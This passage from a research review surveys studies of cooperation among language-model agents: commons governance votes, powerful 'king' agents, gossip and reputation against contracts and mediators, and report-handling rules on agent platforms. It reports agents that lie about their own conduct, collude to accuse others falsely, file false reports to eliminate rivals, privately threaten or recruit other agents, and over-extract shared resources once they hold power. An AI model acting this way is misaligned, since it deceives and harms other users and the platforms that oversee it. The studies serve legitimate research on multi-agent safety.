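Agents can also create their own formal rules. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) has agents vote on a short norm in ordinary language and decide individually whether to punish others. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) instead lets agents in GovSim write laws as short computer programs. A checker tries out each law and shows the voters its immediate effects. If a majority approves, the program enforces the law in every later round. Laws can limit catches, fine offenders,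 redistribute savings or expel members. Because enforcement is automatic, no agent has to give up some of its own payoff to punish another.

Each agent needed 7 tons a month and was permanently eliminated if it fell short and had no savings. Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, with five runs each. When the lake could easily support everyone, every agent survived all twelve months in 30 of 40 runs with laws and 21 of 40 without. The difference was not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons.

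In the harshest version, the lake's capacity gradually fell until it could sustain a catch of only 28 tons a month, enough for four agents. Only one of the 40 groups with laws avoided starvation, and none of the groups without laws did. Agents often proposed expelling members, but voters rarely agreed. Across all three levels of scarcity, voters passed 1.6% of the bills whose preview named someone to expel, compared with 35% of proposed catch limits.

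Rehm's conclusion that voters blocked laws that would have saved their groups is only part of the explanation. Of the 118 such bills in the harshest version, 91 would have expelled at least two agents, although a healthy lake could still feed four agents. Letting one agent enact laws without a vote raised the success rate to only 15%.

Two other changes, longer reasoning and a shared starting treasury of 100 tons, raised the success rate to 27.5%. Agents that reasoned longer passed more laws and succeeded by reducing the number of agents. Groups that started with the treasury mostly succeeded by redistributing it, without expelling anyone.

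Votes also depended heavily on presentation. Rehm varied when one law expelling an agent would take effect. Voters approved it 8% of the time when the preview named an agent who would leave immediately, but 55% when the expulsion would come later and the preview named nobody. About two-thirds of their explanations of votes on the delayed version mentioned the expulsion, so they had not simply overlooked it.

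Under severe scarcity, agents voted for their own removal 34% of the time. Adding a sentence about duty to the community to their prompt raised this to 91%, and adding one about self-interest lowered it to 2.5%. A single sentence in the prompt can therefore change how willing an agent is to accept a loss for the group, and an honor code relies on that willingness.

### When one agent has more power

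Borah gave one of the four agents more power by letting it move last, after seeing what the others had taken. In one version this agent was a "boss", who could take at most $30 a round, like the other agents, and in another it was a "king", who could take everything that remained. In a third version, the king also announced the size of the pool before the others chose, and could lie about it. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the pool lasted all twelve rounds, with five runs for each model and version.

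| Model | Equal power | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Taking everything was usually a bad choice even for a selfish king. If all four agents take $15 from a full pool of $120, each earns $5 from its own share and $15 from the $60 that remains. A king who takes the $75 that the other three leave earns $25 instead of $20, but nobody earns anything afterwards. The extra $5 is worth it only in the last round or if the discount factor is below 0.2. In the surviving runs that Borah illustrates, GPT-4o and o3 kings took little until the final round and then took a large share.

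The other models could often recognize the better strategy. When Borah asked them separately to choose between taking the maximum at once and a sustainable plan that yielded more over time, each of the six models in the table chose the sustainable plan at least 92% of the time. Evidently, a model can recognize the better strategy without following it when in power.

GPT-5 preserved the pool in every run with a boss and in none with a king. The main difference is the $30 limit in the boss version, so the limit probably protected the pool better than the model's own restraint. The other agents had no way to criticize, punish or exclude the king, so the experiment does not show whether a norm could have replaced the limit.

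### A norm or just similar behavior?

If five agents take 10 tons each, they may be following a shared norm, or each may simply have divided 50 tons by five. Their choices would depend on what they expect of one another only if they were following a norm.

Anagnou and Salge propose removing the agents' means of rewarding and punishing one another, and also repeating an experiment many times under similar conditions. If every group ends up doing the same thing, the situation may have determined the result. If different groups settle on different arrangements and enforce them, each group has a norm.

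By this standard, the evidence for a norm in GovSim is weak. GPT-4-turbo agents caught exactly 120 tons each in every run of the replication, as they would if each had calculated the limit independently. Preventing the agents from talking increased overuse, but it took away useful information as well as the chance to blame each other. A cleaner test would let the agents talk but hide each agent's catch, so they could agree on a limit but not tell who had broken it.

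Anagnou and Salge find better evidence in a naming game, in which randomly paired agents gain 100 points if they choose the same name and lose 50 if they don't. Groups of 24 language-model agents settled on a shared name, and different groups chose different ones. But a follow-up study gave agents a choice of two words and found that above a certain group size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. This happened because interaction amplified preferences the models already had. Depending on the model and the words, the threshold ranged from two agents to about 10,000. Uniform behavior on a large platform may therefore reflect the model's training rather than a norm that the agents could have settled on differently.

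Another test for a norm is how a group responds when someone breaks it. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents share a resource for three months, then added a newcomer told to maximize its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. Across the three scenarios, the share of runs that lasted twelve months fell from 53% to 33%, and the average gain fell from 66 units to about 35. In one run, the newcomer took a large catch at first but cut back after talking with the others. Criticism can evidently restrain an offender, but it was often not enough to keep a run going for twelve months.

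Curvo and colleagues disrupted their groups by mixing models. In three groups, one GPT-4o-mini agent joined four DeepSeek-V3 agents. It overfished in the first month, then reduced its catch after the others proposed a limit, and all three groups preserved the lake. With two GPT-4o-mini agents and three DeepSeek-V3 agents, only one group in three preserved it. A single GPT-4o-mini agent among four GPT-4-turbo agents was enough to end the fishery in about four months.

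In one conversation, a GPT-4o-mini agent that had caught 20 tons offered to take 10 if everyone else did the same. The offer looks like a response to social pressure, but learning the limit may have mattered more than being criticized. Groups made up entirely of GPT-4o-mini agents also preserved the lake, without anyone criticizing them, once a sentence in their memory stated the limit.

*NormGym* (2026) tests more directly whether language-model agents can learn a community's unfamiliar norms by interacting with its members. Current agents struggle to do this, and training barely improves their ability to learn from what others do. A platform that wants new agents to follow its norms should therefore state them explicitly instead of expecting the agents to infer them.

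## Reputation against contracts in tests of language models

Agents that share a lake deal with the same neighbors every month, but an agent on a large platform may never meet the same partner twice, so those it helps may be unable to return the favor. Cooperation among such strangers depends on indirect reciprocity, which works only if an agent's future partners learn how it has behaved.

Two studies from 2026 tested whether reputation can lead self-interested language models to cooperate, and their results seem to conflict. In one, reasoning models never cooperated on their own but did in most rounds once they could gossip. In the other, reputation helped much less than contracts.

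### The donation game

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used the donation game, in which a donor can pay a cost c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. Each agent alternates between the two roles and never meets the same partner twice.

Suppose everyone can see what donors do, and nobody helps an agent that has ever refused to give. A donor that always gives pays c now, receives b at its next meeting, pays c at the one after that, and so on:

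−c + δb − δ²c + δ³b − … = (δb − c)/(1 − δ²)

A donor that refuses saves c but never receives help again, so its total from then on is 0. Giving is at least as good as refusing when δb ≥ c, or

δ ≥ c/b

The next gift an agent receives, discounted to the present, must therefore be worth at least as much to it as what it gives up now. Zhu and colleagues set c = 1 and b = 5, so cooperation requires a discount factor of at least 0.2. At δ = 0.99, the value in their main tests, a donor that gives can expect a total payoff of about 198.

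Zhu and colleagues prove that if everyone knows which round is the last, defecting in every round is the only equilibrium, even if all conduct is public. They reach the same conclusion for an endless game in which only the donor and the recipient know what the donor did.

This second result seems to contradict Kandori's, in which the threat of spreading defection keeps strangers honest. The results differ because Zhu and colleagues assume that agents respond only to public information, so cheating one partner doesn't change how anyone else behaves. Preventing repeat meetings alone would not rule out contagion, because A can cheat B, B can then refuse C, and C can later refuse A. However, an endless game without repeat meetings needs an unlimited supply of partners, and in such a large population the defection might never get back to A.

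### Why would a recipient tell the truth?

In the version with gossip, the recipient sends everyone a message about what the donor did. If recipients are truthful, future donors know as much as they would if conduct were public, and cooperation is again possible when δ ≥ c/b. But an agent that expects everyone to defect or lie still does best by defecting, so universal defection remains an equilibrium.

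A recipient neither gains nor loses by telling the truth, because its own future depends only on what others report about it. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium, since nobody can do better by changing strategy, but a small bribe would upset it. So would competition between the two agents, if a false report could remove a rival. Lin and colleagues' learning agent was in a similar position when it met each partner only once, and it gave everyone the same rating.

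The proof for gossip also has a gap. Under its strategy, donors refuse anyone whom a recipient has reported for defecting, whatever the reason. Suppose A has defected and B must decide whether to give to A. If B refuses, as the strategy requires, A truthfully reports the refusal and future donors refuse B as well. B would do better to give up 1 unit and keep a good reputation worth much more, so the threat to punish A is not credible.

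When conduct is public, Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem with a harsher strategy, in which everyone defects forever after a single defection. With gossip, that strategy would tempt victims to lie, because an honest complaint would end all cooperation, including gifts to the victim. A better solution is to excuse agents that refuse to help someone in bad standing, as Stern Judging does. Donors then have to consider whom an agent refused as well as whether it refused.

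### Gossip among copies of one model

The experiments used groups of nine agents, all running on the same model. The prompt described each agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and explained how to look for an equilibrium. After each gift or refusal, the recipient chose one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism, and wrote a message that stayed in a public log. Each run ended after 36 meetings, enough for every pair to meet once, so each agent was a donor only four times. In the endless version, agents were told that the game would continue indefinitely.

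The table shows the percentage of meetings in which donors gave, averaged over five runs. Zhu and colleagues classify the first four as reasoning models. The last two columns come from a test in which recipients could send only a 1 or a 0.

| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, known last round | 1 or 0, no agreed meaning | 1 or 0, agreed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 0 | 100 | 0 | 82 | 100 |
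| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 2 | 20 | 99 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0 | 73 | 0 | 3 | 56 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 69 | 0 | 19 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, not thinking | 0 | 94 | 0 | 87 | 100 |
| GPT-4o mini | 36 | 99 | 96 | 99 | 100 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 | 54 | 10 | 81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 | 0 | 26 | 47 |

The reasoning models never gave without gossip and gave in 69% to 100% of meetings with it, but they almost never gave when they knew which round was last. GPT-4o mini gave nearly every time even with a known last round, although it could not expect to benefit, so its cooperation is weak evidence that gossip changes incentives. Some models' averages are also imprecise. Qwen3-235B's 69%, for example, has a standard error of 24 percentage points.

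Changing the discount factor gives further evidence that the stronger reasoning models were responding to incentives. At δ = 0.1, below the limit of 0.2, DeepSeek-V3.1 with thinking never gave and o4-mini gave in 1% of meetings. At δ = 0.5, DeepSeek gave in 80% of meetings and o4-mini in 97%. Kimi-K2 was much less sensitive, giving in 52% of meetings at 0.1 and 65% at 0.5.

These results may also explain why reasoning models contributed so little in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' games, where nobody could build a reputation. Such models seem to hold back when cooperation is not in their interest, but may cooperate otherwise.

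However, the agents did not have to discover the value of a reputation themselves, because the prompt told donors that the recipient would publish a permanent message about them, and told recipients to use earlier messages to judge whether a donor was trustworthy. When the advice about finding an equilibrium was removed, the two strongest reasoning models still gave every time. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that models also learn ideas about praise, blame and reputation from their training text. The experiment therefore shows that gossip can activate a norm these models already understand, but not that it can create one.

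Gossip, in the form of buyer reviews, also helped in a more realistic market with six sellers and six buyers, where sellers could save money by supplying poor goods. With DeepSeek-V3.1 in thinking mode, reviews raised the share of high-quality goods from 11% to 99%. Sellers running o4-mini supplied high quality 82% of the time without reviews, and reviews barely changed this. In a separate investment game, Kimi-K2 agents invested nothing with or without gossip.

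### Defectors, liars and yes/no signals

A system that works among honest agents may fail when someone tries to exploit it. Zhu and colleagues added an agent that always defected and never sent messages. The other agents gave to it less often as their experience with it accumulated in the log.

They then added two colluding agents that always defected, praised each other and falsely accused the rest. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the colluders. The ordinary agents could compare an accusation with other agents' reports and with their own experience. Two liars could not easily outweigh everyone else, though a larger group might.

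Some false reports came from ordinary agents. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had refused, and Qwen3-235B condemned one that had just given. Neither had anything to gain, so these may have been mistakes. As the opening section showed, such false alarms can make honesty less worthwhile.

Cooperation fell further when donors could report on themselves. DeepSeek-V3.1 in thinking mode still gave every time and reported it truthfully. Qwen3-235B never gave, and reported its conduct truthfully in only 36% of cases. In one explanation, it reasoned that nobody had a record yet, so it could defect, claim to have cooperated, and leave others unsure whom to believe. Kimi-K2 gave in 22% of meetings and Llama 4 Maverick in 15%, far less often than when only recipients could report.

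The yes/no signals tested whether agents need language. The share of meetings in which o4-mini gave was only 20% when the prompt didn't explain the signals, and 99% when it said that 1 meant approval and 0 a warning. Without the explanation, one o4-mini agent said it would not give just to get a signal that nobody was bound to interpret in its favor. For the strongest models, a single digit therefore worked as well as a paragraph, provided everyone knew what it meant. Even with the explanation, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B gave less than they had with full messages.

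A platform may therefore get much of the benefit of gossip by declaring what its ratings mean. This norm is easy to declare, and unlike the written ban on collusion, it gives agents something they can use in their own interest.

### Four devices, six models

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared reputation with three other devices. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, with and without reasoning. They instructed each agent to maximize its own points in four games:

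- *Prisoner's dilemma.* The payoffs are those from the opening section with 1 added to each.
- *Public goods.* Each of three players can contribute 1 point. The program multiplies the total by 1.5 and divides it equally, so a contributor gets back only half a point of its own contribution.
- *Traveler's dilemma.* Two sellers choose a price from 2 to 5. If they match, each earns that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns its own price plus 2, and the other earns that same price minus 2. Undercutting a rival at 5 by charging 4 therefore earns 6, and the same reasoning drives both down to 2.
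- *Trust.* An investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. Each earns 10 if the investor invests and the partner shares, but the partner earns 20 by keeping everything.

When the agents played these games only once, every model except GPT-4o almost always defected, including the models that did not reason at length. Reasoning alone therefore cannot explain the lack of cooperation.

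Under *Repetition*, the same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. They can see what everyone did in the last three rounds and refuse to cooperate with anyone who cheated.

Under *reputation*, players change partners every round but can see a partner's recent games. The simple version shows only the partner's own games. The fuller version also shows the earlier games of the partner's opponents, so a player can check whether a past defection punished someone who deserved it.

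A *mediator* is a third party that moves for any agent that delegates to it, following a plan everyone knows in advance. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good plan is to cooperate if both players delegate and to defect if only one does. An agent that delegates then can't be exploited. With the opening section's payoffs, if one player delegates, the other earns 1 by delegating too and 0 by defecting independently, so neither has a reason to stop delegating.

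A *contract*, as in Haupt and colleagues' work, attaches a payment to each action and takes effect only if every player signs it.

Each agent proposed a mediator or a contract, and the agents then voted on which proposals to approve. The program chose the proposal with the most approvals, breaking ties at random, and carried it out.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all of these devices can support full cooperation among selfish players. For repetition and reputation, δ must be high enough, and the proof for reputation also requires the fuller version with an unlimited history. A weaker result, based on Nash equilibrium, covers the simple version of reputation and shorter histories. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under every device. The theorem therefore doesn't predict which device will work best in practice.

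### Contracts did best, reputation worst

The table shows average earnings on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). The figures for single games are the average payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues report, converted to this scale.

| Device | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
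| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Reputation, simple history | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, fuller history | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediators | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Reputation had some effect in the trust game but almost none in the traveler's dilemma. Giving agents the fuller history, which should help them recognize justified punishment, lowered earnings in all four games. The models may have had trouble with the longer record, which listed games within games. Tewolde and colleagues note that people also tend to judge others by what they did without considering whom they did it to.

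The agents' choices suggest why reputation was weak. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. But they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. If a good record does not bring better treatment, a selfish agent has no reason to earn one. Partners with no history may have received more cooperation partly because agents lack a history only in the first round, before any agent has faced a defection.

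Reputation outperformed contracts in the stag hunt, which Tewolde and colleagues added as a check. In this game, each player does best to cooperate if the other does, so each only needs confidence that the other will. The best joint outcome was worth 5. Average earnings were 4.96 with reputation based on simple histories, 4.89 with fuller histories, 4.33 with contracts and 3.67 without any device. A record of past play seems to help these models coordinate when nobody is tempted to cheat, but it seems to help less when they are tempted.

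Contracts and mediators require less of each agent than reputation does. One agent has to propose a good arrangement, and the others only have to recognize it. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did. Once such a contract is in force, an agent doesn't need to predict what strangers will do. Under reputation, every agent has to read the records, reward the right partners and trust that others will do the same.

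Mediators did worse than contracts partly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its best action but still chose at random to stay unpredictable.

Contracts can also redistribute earnings between the agents. In the public goods game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 0.85 on average under contracts, less than the 1 it would have earned if everyone had defected. Qwen3-30B earned 1.78, more than the 1.5 each agent would have earned from full cooperation. These averages varied greatly between runs, but they show that one agent can do badly under contracts even when total earnings are high.

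### Selecting the models that earn more

Owners might replace an agent that earns little with one that earns more. To simulate this, Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and ran 1,000 steps of selection. Each step multiplied each model's share by e^(0.1u), where u is the model's average payoff in the current population, and then rescaled the shares to add up to 1. If one model earned 1 point more than another, the ratio of its share to the other's therefore grew by about 10.5% per step.

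Without any device, selection reduced average earnings from 0.07 to 0.02. With repetition, mediators or contracts, average earnings rose to between 0.99 and 1. Models that failed to cooperate earned less once their partners could refuse to help them or insist on an agreement, so they gradually disappeared from the population. In the public goods game with contracts, for example, Qwen3-30B did second best in the initial population but finished second worst.

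The result for repetition is encouraging for informal norms, since repetition doesn't require anyone to enforce payments or act for the agents. But selection was limited to six existing models, so an owner couldn't build a new agent designed to exploit the others.

Tewolde and colleagues did not run this simulation for reputation, so it is unknown whether selection would also have raised cooperation there. For repetition, they could record what each model earned in every combination of models, then use that table to calculate earnings in a population of any composition. Under reputation, a model's earnings from a partner also depend on what both did to earlier partners, so no fixed table is enough. They would have had to rerun the game with many different populations.

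### Contracts in richer settings

Contracts also did well in a more complicated test in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), where self-interested agents moved around a board, bargained and traded scarce resources. Contracts led to better outcomes than ordinary trading, especially when the agents could turn them into formal programs. However, a precise program may do badly when conditions change in unforeseen ways.

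*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) extends CoopEval's comparison to a marketplace with several goods. It adds sanctions, courts and the ability to change trading partners, and tests them against attackers with optimized prompts. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) summarizes a marketplace experiment with 18 agents in which a mediator that guaranteed both sides of a trade outperformed both costly sanctions and a court that checked complaints against a public ledger. The experimenters concluded that preventing defection is better than punishing it.

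On a real platform, someone must check whether agents follow a contract and collect any payments due, and agents using a mediator must hand over their decisions to a party that reliably follows its published plan. CoopEval's program did both jobs perfectly and at no charge. The gap between 0.32 with simple reputation and 0.80 with contracts is therefore the most a platform could gain by switching in such games, before it pays for enforcement.

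### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies measure cooperation in similar ways. In the donation game, the share of meetings in which donors give equals the group's earnings as a fraction of the maximum. Zhu and colleagues also ran a simultaneous prisoner's dilemma with changing partners, similar to CoopEval's. With gossip, their reasoning models cooperated in 49% to 100% of cases, while CoopEval's agents reached about 0.4 with either kind of history.

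Zhu and colleagues' agents had more to gain from the future, with δ = 0.99 instead of 0.8, but this difference is unlikely to explain much, although nobody has run CoopEval's reputation test at 0.99. When Tewolde and colleagues tried other values in the prisoner's dilemma, a higher δ did not help. With simple histories, earnings fell from 0.54 at δ = 0.7 to 0.41 at 0.8 and 0.32 at 0.9. All three values of δ are above the limit of 0.5 for that game, so in theory, cooperation need not rise. In the gossip experiment, the largest change for o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 in thinking mode came between 0.1 and 0.5, on either side of the limit.

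The payoffs also differed. A gift in the gossip experiment gave the recipient five times what the donor gave up, compared with twice as much in CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma. CoopEval's agents also saw only the last three rounds, so a defector could expect at most three rounds of punishment. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defector would lose 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 = 1.95 points from that punishment, against a gain of 1 from defecting. This is enough to deter a selfish agent that expects others to punish, but may not deter one that is unsure they will. Still, repetition reached 0.77 in this game with the same payoffs, δ and three-round memory, so small stakes alone cannot explain why reputation did so much worse.

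The form of the record is a more promising explanation. Zhu and colleagues' agents read messages that praised "cooperation" or condemned defection, and the prompt told them to use these messages to judge trustworthiness. CoopEval's agents saw neutral labels such as A0 and A1 with the points each player received, so they had all the facts but no stated rule for using them. The yes/no test also supports this explanation, since a shared meaning raised o4-mini's cooperation from 20% to 99% without adding any other information.

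*The Memory Curse* (2026) offers indirect support. In it, groups of two or three copies of one model repeatedly played the same four kinds of games with the same partners, with a shared record of everyone's past decisions and a 99% chance of another round. Longer recall still made the models less inclined to cooperate. Evidently, a long raw history can undermine cooperation even among copies of one model that are likely to keep playing together. CoopEval found no such effect of memory in repeated games, but it compared histories of only two, three and four rounds.

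Mixed populations may also matter. Zhu and colleagues used groups of copies of one model, which are likely to interpret a message in the same way, while CoopEval's agents had to predict how several different models would respond. The mix clearly mattered under repetition, where selection removed the less cooperative models and raised earnings from 0.59 to 0.99. It may have mattered more under reputation, where an agent can't learn how a partner behaves by playing with it again. In Curvo and colleagues' test, a single GPT-4o-mini agent likewise ruined the fishery for GPT-4-turbo agents.

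Nobody has tested these explanations against each other. An experiment could give CoopEval's models either gossip or raw histories, in either mixed or single-model groups, with the same payoffs throughout. Another version could add a stated rule, such as "help anyone in good standing and refuse anyone else", and leave the history unchanged. Tewolde and colleagues leave reputation systems with built-in norms to future work. If a stated rule closed most of the gap, a declared norm would be a simple alternative to contracts.

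Neither study tests the stronger models released since then. In the gossip experiment, the stronger reasoning models came closest to the theoretical prediction. If that trend continues, newer models should cooperate under a reliable reputation system and defect as soon as they can predict that reputation will stop mattering.

### When agents can choose their partners

On many platforms, an agent can return to partners it trusts and avoid the rest. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests a system called RepuNet that lets agents do this. The test used 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini, some prompted to care about the group and others about themselves. After each meeting, an agent updated its opinion of its partner, could gossip about that partner, and decided whether to stay connected.

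In the prisoner's dilemma, agents cooperated 93% of the time with RepuNet and 9% without it. Participation in a voluntary energy-saving program was 85% with RepuNet and 19% without it, and in an investment game the rates were 98% and 17%. Agents with good reputations formed clusters and cut off those that exploited others.

Gossip contributed little to this result. Without it, the three rates were still 90%, 81% and 96%. They fell to 46%, 29% and 26% when agents could gossip but not form reputations. Agents that could remember and avoid a bad partner had less need for warnings from others. In Zhu and colleagues' donation game, by contrast, no pair met twice and gossip was the only source of information about a new partner. Gossip also gave agents few warnings in the energy-saving scenario, where about 90% of it was positive.

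RepuNet is weaker evidence about purely self-interested agents, because Ren and colleagues made some of its agents prosocial from the start. They also used GPT-4o mini, which kept giving in the donation game when it was told that the game was about to end.

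## When agents abuse the power to report each other

An agent that avoids a bad partner, as in Ren and colleagues' test of RepuNet, protects only itself. A platform can protect everyone by removing offenders that agents report. But a self-interested agent can report a rival that has done nothing wrong. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested whether language-model agents would do this and which rules for handling reports could withstand such false reports.

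### Three settings with written norms

The agents competed in one of three simulated settings, each with norms adapted from a real policy:

- *Product marketing.* Each agent writes a post every round to promote its product. Each of 64 simulated users can vote for one post, and an agent's reward is its number of votes. The norms, based on Meta's advertising policies, prohibit deceptive claims and discriminatory ads, among other things.
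- *Competing chatbots.* Two agents answer the same user request, and the one that wins more votes from five simulated users earns 1 point. The norms come from OpenAI's policies and prohibit harmful answers and privacy violations.
- *Fishery.* Between 4 and 20 agents share a lake that holds at most 3,000 fish, and each can take up to 100 per round. The norms follow a United Nations code for responsible fishing and require sustainable catches and honest reporting.

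The prompt included the norms, a statement that everyone was responsible for reporting violations, and a warning that a report might get its target banned. A banned agent earned nothing for the rest of the simulation. Each simulation lasted 15 rounds, and the researchers ran every configuration with eight random seeds to vary the chance events.

Half the agents in each simulation were compliant and half were not. To create the non-compliant agents, the researchers fine-tuned some models on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three settings. Earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave more generally. They gave other models a prompt that told them to win at all costs, hinted that they could use reports to eliminate rivals, or directly instructed them to do so. The compliant agents were either fine-tuned on good advice and secure code or given a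 friendly prompt.

### When every report led to removal

Under the simplest rule, the platform removed any agent that another agent reported. In the marketing and chatbot settings, the fine-tuned violators filed so many false reports that the platform removed compliant agents nearly as fast as violators. Nobody had trained these models to abuse reports. In its reasoning, one marketing agent decided to report a direct competitor because "it's always good to eliminate competition". A few violators also used private messages to threaten rivals or to recruit other agents to report someone.

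Gossip in Zhu and colleagues' experiment mostly withstood two colluding liars, but here half the population might lie and a single accusation was enough.

In the fishery, the fine-tuned violators filed mostly accurate reports, and the platform removed violators faster than compliant agents. Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference between the fishery and the marketing setting to incentives. If 16 marketers share 64 votes equally, each gets 4. Removing any one of them raises each remaining marketer's share to about 4.27, whether or not the removed agent broke a rule. But removing a fisher that takes 100 fish a round leaves 100 more in the lake, compared with 10 more for a fisher that takes 10. Even a selfish fisher therefore gains most by reporting real overusers.

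Another possible explanation is that violations were easier to see in the fishery, where every agent could read the others' exact catches, while a chatbot agent saw only its last opponent's answer. A difference in the share of violators is a less likely explanation. In the transcripts the researchers checked in detail, their automated judge flagged 55% of fishers and 56% of chatbot agents, so random reports would have been about equally accurate in both settings. Hiding the catches in the fishery would show how much visibility mattered.

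The fishery lost its advantage when violators were prompted to win at all costs. They reported others indiscriminately, and the platform removed most of the fishers within three rounds.

Most of the experiments used Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B. Ye and Steinhardt repeated this first test with fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and again found that reports were mostly false in the marketing and chatbot settings and mostly accurate in the fishery.

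### Five ways to handle a report

The researchers then compared this rule with four others, each meant to fix a weakness in an earlier one.

*Act on every report.* The platform removes the target at once.

One defense is to have a small language model check each report before the platform acts on it. The model reads the norms, the target's visible actions over the last three rounds and the reporter's reason, and the platform removes the target only if the model finds a clear violation. However, every report requires a check, and an agent whose report fails can file another.

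The platform can remove any agent whose report the checker rejects. This stops repeated abuse, but it punishes honest mistakes as severely as deliberate abuse.

*Weight by reliability.* The platform keeps a reliability score for each agent:

(2 + v)/(3 + v + f)

where v is the number of the agent's reports that the checker confirmed and f the number it rejected. A new agent starts at 2/3, or about 0.67. Each report adds the reporter's score to a running total for the target, and the checker steps in only when that total reaches 2/3. A new agent can therefore trigger a check alone, but after one false report its score is 0.5 and somebody has to add to its accusation.

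*Escalate the loss.* Each further false report counts for more than the last. With a penalty factor k, the score becomes

(2 + v)/(3 + v + k·(1 + 2 + … + f))

Ye and Steinhardt set k = 3, so an agent's first false report counts as 3, its second as 6 and its third as 9.

A reporter with two confirmed reports and two false ones has a score of 4/7, or 0.57, under equal weighting, and two reports at that score trigger a check. Under escalation the reporter's score is 4/14, or 0.29, and triggering a check takes three reports at that score.

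Escalation is meant to stop agents from building trust with true reports and then exploiting it to file false ones. Under equal weighting, an agent can restore its starting score by filing two valid reports for every false one, so it could file 100 false reports out of 300 without ever dropping below 2/3. That limit would fall to 42 if every false report counted as 3, and to 9 with escalation.

### No rule won everywhere

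Ye and Steinhardt tested the rules in 12 settings, pairing each of the three environments with each of the four kinds of non-compliant agent. For each rule, they tracked the share of violators and the share of compliant agents that the platform had removed as the rounds passed. They summarized the result as a score, where 1 is equivalent to removing agents at random and higher is better.

| Setting | Non-compliant agents | Every report | Check first | Remove false reporters | Weight by reliability | Escalate |
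|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | **2.76** |
| Marketing | Told to win | 1.97 | **3.38** | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Marketing | Given a hint | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | **2.43** |
| Marketing | Told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | **3.00** | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbots | Fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | **2.39** |
| Chatbots | Told to win | 2.18 | **5.07** | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
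| Chatbots | Given a hint | 1.05 | 2.15 | **5.80** | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbots | Told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | **6.83** | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishery | Fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | **7.65** | 4.47 |
| Fishery | Told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | **1.91** |
| Fishery | Given a hint | 0.97 | 1.15 | **2.00** | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishery | Told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | **2.45** | 1.56 | 2.23 |

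Escalation ranked first in four of the 12 settings, second in seven and third in one. Removing false reporters ranked first in five, all with prompts that encouraged violators to abuse reports. Such violators file many false reports, so this rule soon removes them. Its average score across all settings was also slightly higher than escalation's, 3.03 against 2.76. But among fine-tuned chatbots it did worse than random removal, and it also removed compliant agents for honest mistakes. Escalation never scored below 1.77, so it is the safer choice for a platform that doesn't know what kind of violators to expect.

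Small differences in the table mean little. With fine-tuned marketers and a penalty factor of 3, escalation scored 2.76 over eight runs in the main experiment but 3.40 over four runs in a separate test of the penalty factor. Among marketers told to win, the top three rules scored between 3.25 and 3.38, so their order could easily change with more runs.

Simulations of 15 rounds are also too short to show that, over years of use, the most active honest reporters would gradually lose their influence under escalation. Suppose an honest agent is wrong once in every ten reports. After 100 reports, its score is 0.89 under equal weighting but only 0.36 under escalation, where it keeps falling toward zero. The checker's own errors also lower its score. The platform could let old false reports expire, but this would also help agents that abuse the system.

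### What checking costs

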